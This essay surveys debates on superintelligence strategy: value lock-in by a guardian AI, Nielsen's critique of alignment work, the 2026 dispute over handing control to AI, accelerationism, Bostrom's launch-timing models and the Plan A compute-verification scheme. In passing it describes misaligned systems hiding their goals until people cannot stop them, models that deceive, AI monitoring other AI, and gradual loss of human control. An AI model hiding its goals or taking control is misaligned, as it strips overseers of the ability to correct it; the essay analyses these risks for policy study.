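A guardian that can hold its goals fixed for a million years can also do so when those goals are wrong. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), uses the term "value lock-in" for an event that causes one set of values to persist for an extremely long time. He points out that almost every past generation had moral views that now seem appalling. If the rulers of 1700 had been able to build a perfect guardian of their values, slavery might never have ended.

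A guardian with badly chosen goals could protect everyone from pandemics and still cause an existential catastrophe without killing anybody. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's evidence that AI could make institutions last also applies to such a guardian.

Keeping the guardian correctable avoids this, but anyone with the authority to correct its goals could also corrupt them. The supposedly permanent solution would then be only as reliable as the institution that oversaw it. If there were a constant 0.1 per cent chance each year that the people in charge misused this power, it would happen after 1,000 years on average. Requiring many separate groups to approve each change would reduce the chance of misuse, but it would also make mistakes harder to fix.

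One compromise would be to make the protection permanent but leave questions about values open. The guardian would prevent extinction and the seizure of power, and people could keep arguing about everything else indefinitely. This is much less dangerous than asking a machine to bring about the best possible world, because far fewer of its goals have to be right. But it still requires a lasting decision about what counts as a threat. A guardian told to prevent dangerous research, for instance, might block work that would have revealed a flaw in its design.

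### Nielsen's case against making alignment the goal

Nielsen objects to the whole emphasis on alignment. He thinks people confuse controlling a superintelligence with being safe from it, and compares them to a swimmer with weak arms who wants to reach the Olympics. Stronger arms would help up to a point, but a swimmer who lifts weights all day will still swim badly. Nielsen sees alignment as a similar subsidiary goal, one that can damage the main goal of making the arrival of superintelligence safe for humanity.

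Nielsen's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano began developing in the mid-2010s. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they rate highly. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, and RLHF made ChatGPT much more polite. That helped ChatGPT become one of the most quickly adopted consumer products in history, and its success helped start a very well-funded race to build superintelligence. Nielsen expects the pattern to repeat, because each improvement in alignment makes a more powerful system acceptable to customers and governments.

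Christiano defended the work in a 2023 essay, arguing that without it people would have underestimated what AI systems could do for longer, and that progress would have been slower at first but more abrupt once they realised their mistake. His argument is a reasonable defence of one technique that others would probably have found anyway. It is less reassuring about alignment work in general, because Nielsen argues that companies will keep paying for whatever makes their products easier to sell.

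Alignment methods also spread to people with other aims. Armed forces and intelligence agencies can adapt them, and others can retrain a model to remove its safeguards. Nielsen argues that "Understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear goal and that success can be tested against the world, whereas safeguards depend on people agreeing about which truths are too dangerous to share, and they don't agree. He gives the example of quantum mechanics, which made much of modern medicine and electronics possible but also led to nuclear weapons, and says people could not have had the benefits without the dangers.

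He adds that a system's safety depends on its environment. Designing a safe match wouldn't make fire safe, because much of the protection comes from building codes, alarms and fire brigades. Similarly, an aligned superintelligence released into a world where anyone could make a plague wouldn't be safe, even if it never misbehaved. Nielsen thinks there may be few or no environments in which superintelligence would be safe, depending on which recipes for ruin exist.

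A reader of the essay suggested that careful developers could align a superintelligence to a principle such as never developing technology that human institutions can't keep up with. People have sometimes foreseen dangerous technologies early. Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction years before anyone discovered fission, and biologists are warning about mirror life long before it exists. A superintelligence should be at least as good at foreseeing such dangers. But the principle would only limit what that system invents, and a rival system's makers might choose a different one.

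Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works with Nielsen at the Astera Institute, put the singleton objection to him. Byrnes argued that if the world is heading for one dominant superintelligence, everything depends on what that system wants, so "alignment is the goal". Nielsen answered that he had never denied that alignment could be a goal, but had called it a subsidiary one that companies would always pay for, so an extra researcher would do more good elsewhere. He also thinks alignment work so far has made a singleton less likely but brought forward the date when one could arrive. He doesn't explain this, but one possible reason is that methods shared by several companies help all of them build usable systems, so no single company pulls ahead.

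Byrnes is right that if there is going to be a singleton, its alignment matters more than any vaccine or filter. Nielsen's answer, which is about who will pay for alignment work, is only partly convincing. Companies have little commercial reason to fund research on controlling a system far more intelligent than its supervisors, because no current product needs it, and Hubinger's admission suggests that too little of this research is being done. Some alignment research is therefore non-market safety by Nielsen's own standard. For example, Christiano's Alignment Research Center is working on a theoretical backup in case present methods fail completely.

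Nielsen and Leong agree on more than their exchange suggests. Nielsen writes that other people will also build superintelligence, with conflicting aims, unless one organisation that controls or embodies an aligned system rises to "totalitarian dominance". Leong's stable solution seems to need something with at least the power to stop those other people, though the two disagree about whether anyone should want that.

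### Would it have to replace governments?

In the discussion after Leong's comment, another commenter argued that a superintelligence aligned in this strong sense would have to dissolve existing human institutions, which would naturally oppose it. Solving the technical problem would probably produce a superintelligence loyal to one state, or one that served a corporation and converted everything it could reach into economic output. The commenter considered both outcomes existential catastrophes.

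The same commenter thought the plan was outdated. In the 2000s, the small research group around Yudkowsky could imagine building a friendly superintelligence more or less in a basement. But advanced AI turned out to need enormous computing power, which only large companies can pay for and governments can easily restrict. The commenter predicted that by 2027, the public would react to a private project to replace all governments with an AI system much as it would to a private project to overthrow them with nuclear weapons.

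A defender of Leong's view replied that dissolving institutions was only one possibility. Developers could tell the superintelligence to preserve existing governments and only give advice, or to intervene only against existential or nearly existential dangers. Countries could build it together, or the rest could let a few build it in exchange for United Nations observers and a say in the design. Rival groups might also build their own systems, which could later merge.

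The first commenter was unpersuaded, arguing that a joint project would in effect need a world government and a moral philosophy that all of humanity accepted. The commenter also argued that a system that only advised existing leaders would serve those leaders, and that merging several badly aligned systems wouldn't produce a well-aligned one.

These replies are too strong in places. Countries that disagree deeply have still agreed on treaties against particular weapons, so they might, without settling moral philosophy, agree on a short list of things a guardian should prevent. An AI adviser available to everybody, instead of only to leaders, would also be much less likely to entrench those leaders. But the commenter is right about the central difficulty. Governments can ignore a guardian that only advises them, and a guardian with the power to stop them is a higher authority than they are,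 even if it leaves every parliament in place.

### The dispute over handing control to AI

By late 2026 leading figures at AI companies were arguing publicly about whether people should transfer control to AI systems, a plan critics call "handoverism". On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Their reasoning resembles Leong's. They consider it irrational to refuse an AI system's protection once it can prevent disasters better than any person can, just as they think people should drive far less once self-driving cars are safer.

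Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people shouldn't accept handing society over to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Anthropic disputed how its leadership had been portrayed. A spokesperson told Mills that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often advocated human control, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

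Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He noted that supporters of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He argued that legitimacy and self-determination would matter more even if they were right, and that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

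Amodei's objection differs from Nielsen's because it would hold even if the guardian never made a mistake. Leong's case rests on the machine being more reliable than human institutions, and Amodei denies that reliability is enough to justify rule. A defender of the guardian could answer that self-government is of no use if humanity is extinct, and that a machine confined to preventing extinction would take away little self-government. That is a fair answer if the machine's powers can be kept that narrow.

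Amodei distinguishes governing from particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he thinks AI systems should often do. He told the *New York Times* in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. But he also wants limits on some jobs, and Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build one frontier model after another without meaningful human supervision or understanding. A guardian that had to keep improving itself to stay ahead of its rivals would need to do something very similar.

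Control could also pass to AI systems without anyone planning it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes this in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay OpenAI published as his personal view. He imagines a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the money, all better than people could. Human managers would only slow it down, so they would have a strong incentive to step aside. If this happened throughout the economy, people would lose their primacy through ordinary competition. Ball's "silent consensus" is the widespread and mostly unspoken assumption that human primacy will end in a way like this.

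In Ball's scenario, whether people did well would depend on whether the machines happened to value them. Nobody would have tested whether the systems were reliable enough to rule, or decided that they were. The scenario therefore lacks the main attraction of Leong's plan, that people build a system to be the guardian and give it power only if it is aligned.

Ball calls his position "human chauvinism", according to *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI*, The Harvard Salient's critical account of the October lecture on which he based the essay. In the lecture, he argued for limiting how powerful AI systems become, restricting some information about AI to a trusted few, and perhaps nationalising the industry. He preferred agreements and incentives to direct regulation, which he feared would drive the work underground. The Harvard Salient objected that this would create a government-backed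 monopoly, and Buterin would probably object to that too.

Leike also rejects the silent consensus, according to Mowshowitz, and so does Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI. Barak argued in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence. He now proposes that people use AI systems to monitor and control other AI systems. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world.

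This is the most serious alternative to a singleton of the proposals in the dispute, because it needs no single ruler and lets people keep the final say. But a constant lead wouldn't be enough. If misaligned systems are always six months behind, they reach any fixed level of danger six months after the aligned ones do. Defences would have to improve so quickly that the level needed to cause a catastrophe always stayed above what misaligned systems could do. Barak himself thinks that on the present path people will fail and soon lose control. Mowshowitz points out that the proposal also needs a cap on the rate of AI progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce.

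Competition makes any promise to keep control harder to honour. An OpenAI employee who writes under the name roon remarked that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that the most successful organisations of recent decades are those that gave more of themselves to machines. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, wants governments to require AI companies to report how much of their own research they have automated. Governments could then at least see how far a handover had gone before it became hard to reverse.

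Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's statement matches his earlier public remarks, but wonders what democratic control of a superintelligence would mean in practice. He thinks most company leaders have no better plan than a handover, though they know people don't want one. The alternatives he has seen are either worse or too unstable to last, except for not building superintelligence. Leong's objection also applies to that plan, because people would have to keep up the ban for as long as anyone could break it.

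## Accelerationism: the case for arriving sooner

If no ban on superintelligence can last, people might do better to build it quickly and enjoy the benefits. Accelerationists favour speed for several reasons, from faith in markets to a theory about physics. The argument most relevant to buying time comes mainly from economists and philosophers outside the movement. They point out that the present world is dangerous too, so reaching a safe one sooner could reduce the total risk.

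### Effective accelerationism and Andreessen's manifesto

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 among pseudonymous Twitter users. Its name plays on effective altruism, a movement with many members who worry about AI risk. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that the best-known founder, "Beff Jezos", was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

Verdon set out the movement's thinking in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. He describes life, intelligence, companies and states as successive ways in which matter organises itself to capture energy. He considers capitalism a form of intelligence because competition moves resources to the organisations that use them best. He wants people to speed up this process and let markets find uses for each new technology. He also writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate",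 and expects intelligence to leave biology behind in order to spread to the stars.

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Netscape and of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on 16 October 2023. It is about 5,200 words of short statements, many beginning "We believe". His main claim, that technology drives growth and growth improves people's lives, is more conventional than Verdon's. He argues that free markets lift people out of poverty, whereas centralised systems have no need to look after individuals (Fortune, 2023). He also hopes for a much larger human population, with some people living on other planets, whereas Verdon is indifferent to biology.

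The word "accelerationism" is older. In 1972 the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari suggested that the revolutionary path might be to push the market's disruptive forces further instead of withdrawing from them. In the 1990s Nick Land and others at the University of Warwick imagined capitalism ending in machines that surpass and eliminate humanity. Benjamin Noys, a critic, popularised the name in 2010. Left-wing writers such as Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams later hoped to use automation to move beyond capitalism. In his notes, Verdon credits Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and Andreessen lists Land among his "patron saints", but neither man shares the French philosophers' interest in overthrowing the market.

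### Does slowing AI cost lives?

Marc Andreessen believes "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", as he wrote in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen*. He thinks AI could prevent many deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics, and he calls it "a form of murder" to block the AI that would have saved those people.

Delaying superintelligence has a real downside. Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die each day from all causes, or about 62 million a year. If an aligned superintelligence could prevent nearly all of these deaths, each year of waiting would be terrible. A writer in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine. Even if no one is, a pause on the strongest general-purpose models could slow medicine, because medical researchers use those models too.

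The same writer also considered the deaths that AI could cause. With 8.3 billion people alive, each percentage point of risk that AI kills everyone amounts to 83 million expected deaths. A one-year delay that lowers the risk by one point therefore saves more lives than it loses, even if superintelligence would have ended all other deaths and nobody born later counts. Under those assumptions, a delay that lowers the risk by only half a point loses more lives than it saves. Andreessen's claim about "any" deceleration is therefore wrong, and whether a particular delay is worthwhile depends on how much it lowers the risk.

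His charge of murder would also apply to a regulator who insists on testing a new drug, since some patients will die waiting for the trial to finish. But the trial saves lives if the drug is poisonous. Many of AI's medical benefits may not require a superintelligence, so a rule that held back only the most dangerous systems would sacrifice fewer of them.

### Is competition safer than central control?

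Verdon's case for competition draws on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. Verdon argues by analogy that a society that tries many approaches will adapt faster than one that follows a single plan. He adds that regulators rely on models too simple for a complex society, that information gets worse as it travels up a hierarchy, and that corruption at the top can spoil the whole system. These are good reasons not to give one body control of everything, and Buterin shares some of them.

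But fitness in Fisher's theorem means success in reproducing. A virus that spreads faster is fitter than its rivals, even if it harms the people who catch it. In a market, companies grow by giving customers what they will pay for, which leaves out much of the non-market safety that Nielsen wants. A commenter under *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* thought the main disagreement between e/acc and its critics was whether markets alone make AI systems aligned.

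Trial and error also works only if people survive the errors and can learn from them. If 20 companies try different designs, and 19 work well but one produces a superintelligence that destroys humanity, the 19 successes don't help.

The case for competition is about how many developers there should be, not how fast they should go. A government could allow ten rivals and require each to pass the same safety test, and a monopolist could still rush. McAleese expects racing to get worse as the number of teams grows, partly because teams with small budgets may be unable to afford safety staff.

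### Is progress impossible to stop?

Andreessen writes that the "techno-capital machine" spirals upwards without end, and Verdon considers it practically impossible to control a chaotic, changing society from above. Taken literally, these claims undermine the argument that slowing AI down would kill people. If nobody could slow AI down, nobody would die from a slowdown, and accelerationists would have no reason to campaign against one.

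The weaker claim that people usually find ways around restrictions is more plausible, but an imperfect restriction can still delay a technology for years. Even if somebody will certainly build superintelligence one day, it doesn't follow that people should build it now. A patient who needs an operation may still have good reason to wait for a better surgeon.

But a pause could make later progress more sudden. If companies stopped training new AI systems while chips kept improving, many more teams could afford to build a superintelligence when the pause ended, a problem known as a hardware overhang. In McAleese's worst case, anyone could build one on a personal computer. Large companies could reduce the overhang by buying more hardware now, but McAleese warns that this might leave less time for alignment research. Slowing hardware progress too would avoid this problem, though chip makers have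 strong reasons to resist.

### Does physics favour growth?

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* puts dissipative adaptation, a theory the physicist Jeremy England proposed to help explain the origin of life, at the core of e/acc. According to the theory, matter driven by an outside source of energy can rearrange itself in ways that absorb and release that energy more effectively. Verdon goes much further and concludes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder). He therefore sees the growth of civilisation as following the "will of the universe".

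A system can use up energy quickly without becoming more intelligent. A forest fire releases the energy in wood much faster than a living forest or a town burning the wood in stoves. Thermodynamics also determines which changes can happen, but not how fast. For example, diamond is less stable than graphite at everyday pressures, yet diamonds last for billions of years.

Even if physics made rapid growth likely, that wouldn't make it good. A commenter under Verdon's notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the will of the universe is for her nutrients to return to the soil.

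Verdon might also regard it as progress if AI systems replaced humanity and spread through the galaxy, whereas human extinction is an existential catastrophe by the usual definition. He expects conscious machines to outcompete unconscious ones, so that something of value would survive. But evolution favours whatever spreads best, and his notes don't show that spreading requires consciousness. His argument gives no reason to hurry to people who want humanity to survive.

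### When waiting is dangerous too

A much better argument for speed starts from the dangers people face while they wait. The earlier formula gives the chance of reaching safety as q × s/(s + h), where s is the yearly rate at which a permanent solution arrives, q is the chance that it works, and h is the yearly hazard from other dangers. Going faster raises s but may lower q. The numbers in the table are illustrations, not estimates.

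| Case | s | h | q | Chance of reaching safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 1% | 0.9 | 60% |
| Twice as fast, equally careful | 4% | 1% | 0.9 | 72% |
| Twice as fast, less careful | 4% | 1% | 0.7 | 56% |
| Same speed, half the danger | 2% | 0.5% | 0.9 | 72% |

Doubling the speed helps only if q stays above 0.75. Halving the other dangers at the original speed gives 72 per cent, the same as doubling the speed without any loss of care.

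The case for haste also weakens as other dangers shrink. If h is only 0.1 per cent, the chance of success starts at 86 per cent, and doubling the speed raises it to 88 per cent. Speeding up then reduces total risk only if it lowers q by less than about two percentage points. Anyone who wants to accelerate AI to reduce total risk therefore needs to show that the other dangers are large and that hurrying does little harm to alignment.

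### Growing out of danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, in which richer societies spend more on safety, grew out of a 2020 paper by Aschenbrenner alone. According to Bostrom's summary of that paper, faster growth could shorten the dangerous period and improve the chance of long-run survival, even if it raised the risk at first.

Suppose growth will take 40 years to make the world safe, and the hazard until then is 0.5 per cent a year. The chance of surviving is 82 per cent. If the economy grows twice as fast and the dangerous period lasts 20 years, the chance rises to 90 per cent. But if the danger comes from new inventions rather than the passage of time, faster growth brings the same inventions in half the time, so the hazard doubles to 1 per cent a year and the chance of surviving stays at 82 per cent.

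The result in favour of speed depends on richer societies buying that safety. It also depends on protective technology speeding up along with dangerous technology, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample showed. Accelerating AI alone might not achieve this, because AI could speed up weapons more than vaccines and alignment research.

Charles Jones's 2024 model weighs the growth that AI brings against a constant yearly risk that it causes extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, how long the AI should run depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. People could also tolerate much more risk if AI reduced deaths from other causes.

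A simpler gamble with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth six units of welfare, and AI would permanently raise income tenfold but carry some risk of immediate death.

- If the extra income adds 2.3 units a year, people should accept a risk of up to 28 per cent.
- If they soon run out of things worth buying and it adds only 0.9 units, the limit is 13 per cent.
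- If AI also doubles the years they have left, the 13 per cent limit rises to 57 per cent.

Longer life matters so much because people can enjoy it however rich they already are.

### How large are the other dangers?

McAleese compares AI with the dangers it might remove, and reaches a result less favourable to acceleration. Using Toby Ord's estimates, McAleese puts the combined existential risk from natural disasters, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics at about 0.003 per cent a year. McAleese guesses that each year of alignment research lowers AI risk by one percentage point, which is about 300 times the risk these dangers add in a year. If there were no other dangers, humanity could wait 1,000 years without much additional risk.

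The dangers of other new technologies are a stronger reason to hurry. Ord puts the existential risk this century at one in 30 from engineered pandemics, one in 30 from unforeseen human-made dangers and one in 50 from other human-made dangers. Together these come to about 8 per cent, close to his 10 per cent for AI. These dangers motivated Bostrom's old proposal to build superintelligence first, which McAleese calls the reordering strategy. McAleese objects that it leaves less time to solve alignment.

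Even these larger figures don't justify haste if alignment research progresses as McAleese assumes. Spread evenly over the century, 8 per cent is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, far below the one point gained by waiting a year. The result would reverse if the risks were concentrated in a few years, if Ord's estimates were far too low, or if a year of research lowered the risk from AI by only 0.05 points.

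### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for ageing, a condition that is otherwise fatal. He considers only the interests of people alive today, an approach philosophers call person-affecting, and leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it at once would increase average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everybody is below 97 per cent, because 3 per cent of 1,400 is about 40. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold falls to 33 per cent. The model leaves out people's aversion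 to risk and the possibility of waiting, so a risk below these thresholds is not necessarily acceptable.

A second model allows for waiting. The table gives some of Bostrom's results for how long to wait before launching, assuming that alignment research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year.

| Share of risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
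|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

When progress is very slow, launching early is mostly better because waiting gains little. Very fast progress reduces the risk so quickly that long waits are unnecessary. The longest delays in the table come from high initial risks combined with slow or moderate progress.

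The results also depend on how much people value distant years. If they value each year of life 3 per cent less than the one before, and the initial risk is 50 per cent with 1 per cent progress, the best choice changes from an immediate launch to a delay of 29 years. The promised centuries of life are then worth much less, while the risk of dying soon counts almost in full. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as life now, an immediate launch is best again.

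Another assumption makes the model favour launching too early. It converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, but the actual rate is only about 0.75 per cent, or 62 million deaths a year among 8.3 billion people. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so a short delay would lose far fewer lives than the model implies. If the initial AI risk is 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, waiting a year lowers it by two percentage points. At the model's death rate, the wait also lowers the average person's chance of being saved by two points, because 2.5 per cent of people die before a launch that would have had an 80 per cent chance of saving them. At the actual death rate, that loss is only 0.6 points. The best delay then grows from eight months to about 11 years, or a little less because the death rate of people alive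 today will rise as they age.

In many scenarios in Bostrom's more elaborate models, it is best to develop a sufficiently capable system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects alignment research to progress fastest just after such a system exists, when researchers can study it directly. Developers would have to stop when the technology is most valuable and their rivals may be close behind, and keep the system from doing harm while they study it. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for example by pushing the work into secret or military projects.

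### Whose lives count?

Mowshowitz (2026), in a section of *AI #156 Part 2* headed "A Very Bad Paper", objects most strongly to the paper's exclusion of future people. Under the paper's assumptions, everyone alive should accept worldwide infertility in exchange for one extra second of life each. Mowshowitz also considers the 1,400-year figure a serious error, but halving it lowers the 97 per cent threshold only to 94 per cent. The exclusion of future people matters more, because including them could reverse the conclusion. If future generations count at all heavily, a small reduction in extinction risk can justify a long delay, as Bostrom himself showed in 2003.

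Mowshowitz also reports that when asked what risk they would accept, most people gave a figure below 1 per cent. Many care about their children's future or the survival of humanity, not only their own lifespan. Bostrom thinks people's concern for one another largely cancels out, because the young and the old care about each other. This argument doesn't cover concern for people who are not yet born.

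The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's paper says nothing about consent. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's people before building superintelligence. The need for consent is especially clear because, as Bostrom shows, the best launch date differs from person to person. Someone who is 80 and ill has much more to gain from an early launch than a healthy 20-year-old, who has time to wait for a safer one. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* adds a related worry that people who care only about their own survival should be willing to take larger risks than would be good for humanity.

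Bostrom told critics that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or endorse it all things considered. Mowshowitz accepts that the paper states its limits but thinks its framing made readers likely to miss them. The paper concludes that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, but one version calls this clear and another calls it only plausible.

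### Accelerationists in 2026

Andreessen shows no sign of changing his position. On 1 January 2026 his firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a 2023 podcast episode in which he and his co-founder discuss the manifesto. By then accelerationists had also begun to fund political campaigns. Early in the year, according to Mowshowitz, a political fund linked to OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and the software company Palantir was spending heavily against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York. Bores wanted independent safety tests for frontier AI and mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents.

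OpenAI's leaders sent mixed signals about AI regulation. Greg Brockman, its president, confirmed that his donations to a fund opposed to AI regulation were an extension of his work at the company. Around the same time, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency to coordinate on AI. Someone can want both international coordination and few domestic rules, but a politician who had just faced the fund's advertisements might doubt that OpenAI's leaders did.

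The US government's case for speed rested on competition with China rather than on thermodynamics. The White House pressed Utah to abandon an AI bill, which it called "unfixable". An official objected that the bill resembled California's SB 53, a law that critics say burdens American companies as they compete with China. Mowshowitz found the objection odd, because David Sacks, an investor who advised the White House on AI, had considered SB 53 a potentially acceptable national standard. Utah's bill went further in some respects, such as by requiring quarterly reports and child protection plans.

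Häggström also counts Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the accelerationists. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published early in 2026, Amodei described at length how AI could go wrong but insisted on pushing ahead. Verdon, by contrast, thinks there is little to fear. If everybody agreed to stop, someone who races because others will race anyway might do so, but someone who believes that progress follows the will of the universe would still have no reason to.

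Bostrom, whose earlier work persuaded many people to worry about AI, looks like a convert to accelerationism. Häggström writes that the 2026 paper shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. But Bostrom has changed the question he asks more than his answer to it. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book, he had already argued that concern for existing people favours speed, because advanced technology might save them from dying.

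## Agreed slowdowns: buying time for everyone at once

Häggström counted Dario Amodei among the accelerationists, but in September 2026 Amodei asked the whole industry, and eventually other countries, to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build their next models. If one company slows down alone, its rivals may build the same dangerous systems only slightly later, whereas an agreement that covers all of them delays those systems.

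People who share Leong's view that defences only buy time have a reason to want such an agreement, because nobody yet knows how to align the superintelligence Leong hopes for. In the earlier comparison of hasty and careful builders, working at half the speed was worthwhile because it raised the solution's chance of success from 50 to 80 per cent. A rise to 67 per cent would have been enough to break even.

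### What people would do with the time

Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive people or act on their own to any great extent. He thinks studying them would have taught researchers very little about alignment. Researchers can now study models that do deceive people and act on their own, and he believes even one or two extra years of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

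Daniel Kokotajlo thinks alignment will probably take longer. In an 80,000 Hours interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), he argued that a misaligned system might hide its goals until people could no longer stop it, so developers can't rely on noticing each fault and fixing it. They would probably have to halt several times and restart some training runs. He doubts human researchers alone would finish in a decade. He finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast as people could finish in a few years, but only if they are aligned themselves.

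More time would also help defences that people build slowly. In the earlier example, a country cleans the air in 5 per cent of its buildings each year. If it began in 2027, it would reach 15 per cent by 2030 and 65 per cent by 2040. A virus with an R of 3 would have an R of about 2.6 in 2030 and 1.4 in 2040. It would still spread in 2040, but respirators and vaccines would need to cut transmission by much less to stop it.

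Governments would need some of the time to write laws and train inspectors. Amodei also wants the public to have longer to debate how society should use AI.

### How Plan A would work

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a slowdown through a story about the years to 2040. The project calls the strategy Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), who announced it in July, called it "the least bad plan we currently know of".

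In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. Kokotajlo sums up the deal in four principles. The countries buy time by preventing an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better and better successors. Companies publish almost everything about how they train their models, but keep customers' conversations private. Other companies and countries catch up, so no small group controls the only powerful AI. The countries can reverse much of the progress if the deal fails.

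The deal depends on controlling computer chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text, explains the method in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them, all in the United States, China or countries under their influence.
2. They find the existing chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and sales records reveal many of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5 per cent.
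3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors can check what the other is computing.

No world regulator would run this system. Each country would regulate its own companies, and everyone could check what the others were doing.

The fourth principle deals with the hardware overhang that would build up during a slowdown. If the deal collapsed after some years, the two sides could resume the race with ten or even 100 times as much computing power. The plan therefore places new data centres where the other side could destroy them, an arrangement the project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Séb Krier, a former British government official and a critic of the plan, notes that it puts some of them in Canada and Mongolia.

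Destroying data centres would remove the extra hardware but not the extra knowledge. If algorithms only doubled in efficiency each year, ten years of published research would let developers do about 1,000 times as much with the old hardware, so the race would restart from a much more dangerous point than it had reached in 2029.

In the Plan A scenario, AI systems are better than the top human experts at everything by the mid-2030s. The countries then pause development while researchers work on alignment, and they could extend the pause indefinitely. This resembles Bostrom's advice to develop a capable system quickly and then wait, except that Plan A also slows development before the pause.

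Kokotajlo and his colleagues estimate a 5 to 20 per cent chance that governments adopt something like Plan A. Even if they do, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent. He thinks that under current conditions AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people. If the risk without a deal is 50 per cent, Plan A would cut it by 35 percentage points. Multiplying that by the chance of adoption gives an expected reduction of about two to seven points.

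### Checking that nobody cheats

The two governments would not need to trust each other, but they would need equipment that does not yet exist in a usable form. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one design. Network taps record the data that passes between chips. The data centre's operator commits to these records in advance, so any later alteration would be obvious. Inspectors choose some records at random and check them in a room with no outside connections, for instance by rerunning the computation on separate hardware.

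Random checks can catch large-scale cheating with few inspections. If 1 per cent of a data centre's jobs broke the rules, inspectors who re-ran 500 jobs would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. If only 0.1 per cent broke the rules, the chance would fall to 39 per cent, so inspectors would have to re-run far more jobs.

The hardware would cost less than $10 billion at first and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the interview. Alexander expected it to take one or two years to develop. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a non-expert's survey of the research, reported that it still wasn't ready in December 2026. A treaty to stop training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and better equipment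 would mainly let governments turn the data centres back on.

### Would the deal give governments too much power?

Krier argues that states are responsible for more of history's horrors than companies. He thinks that network taps and the ability to shut down most training would give governments tools for repression. He also thinks the inspections would detect countries breaking the deal but not officials abusing it.

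In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project replies that the American government already has most of this power. It can look inside data centres, and the president can commandeer a company or block its exports. The taps would let the public and foreign governments see what the American government can already see.

This is a good answer about legal powers. But equipment that runs every day is more dangerous than a power officials rarely use, and publishing information restrains a government only if people are free to object to what they read. Krier asks whether the project understands how the Chinese state works. Giving inspectors only random samples, in sealed rooms, would reduce the danger of spying more than publicity would.

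Krier also compares the plan to central planning and prefers the trial and error that societies usually rely on to cope with new technology. The project answers that private companies would do the experimenting and regulators would ban only the most dangerous methods. Ten extra years would allow much more trial and error than a race that ends in a few months.

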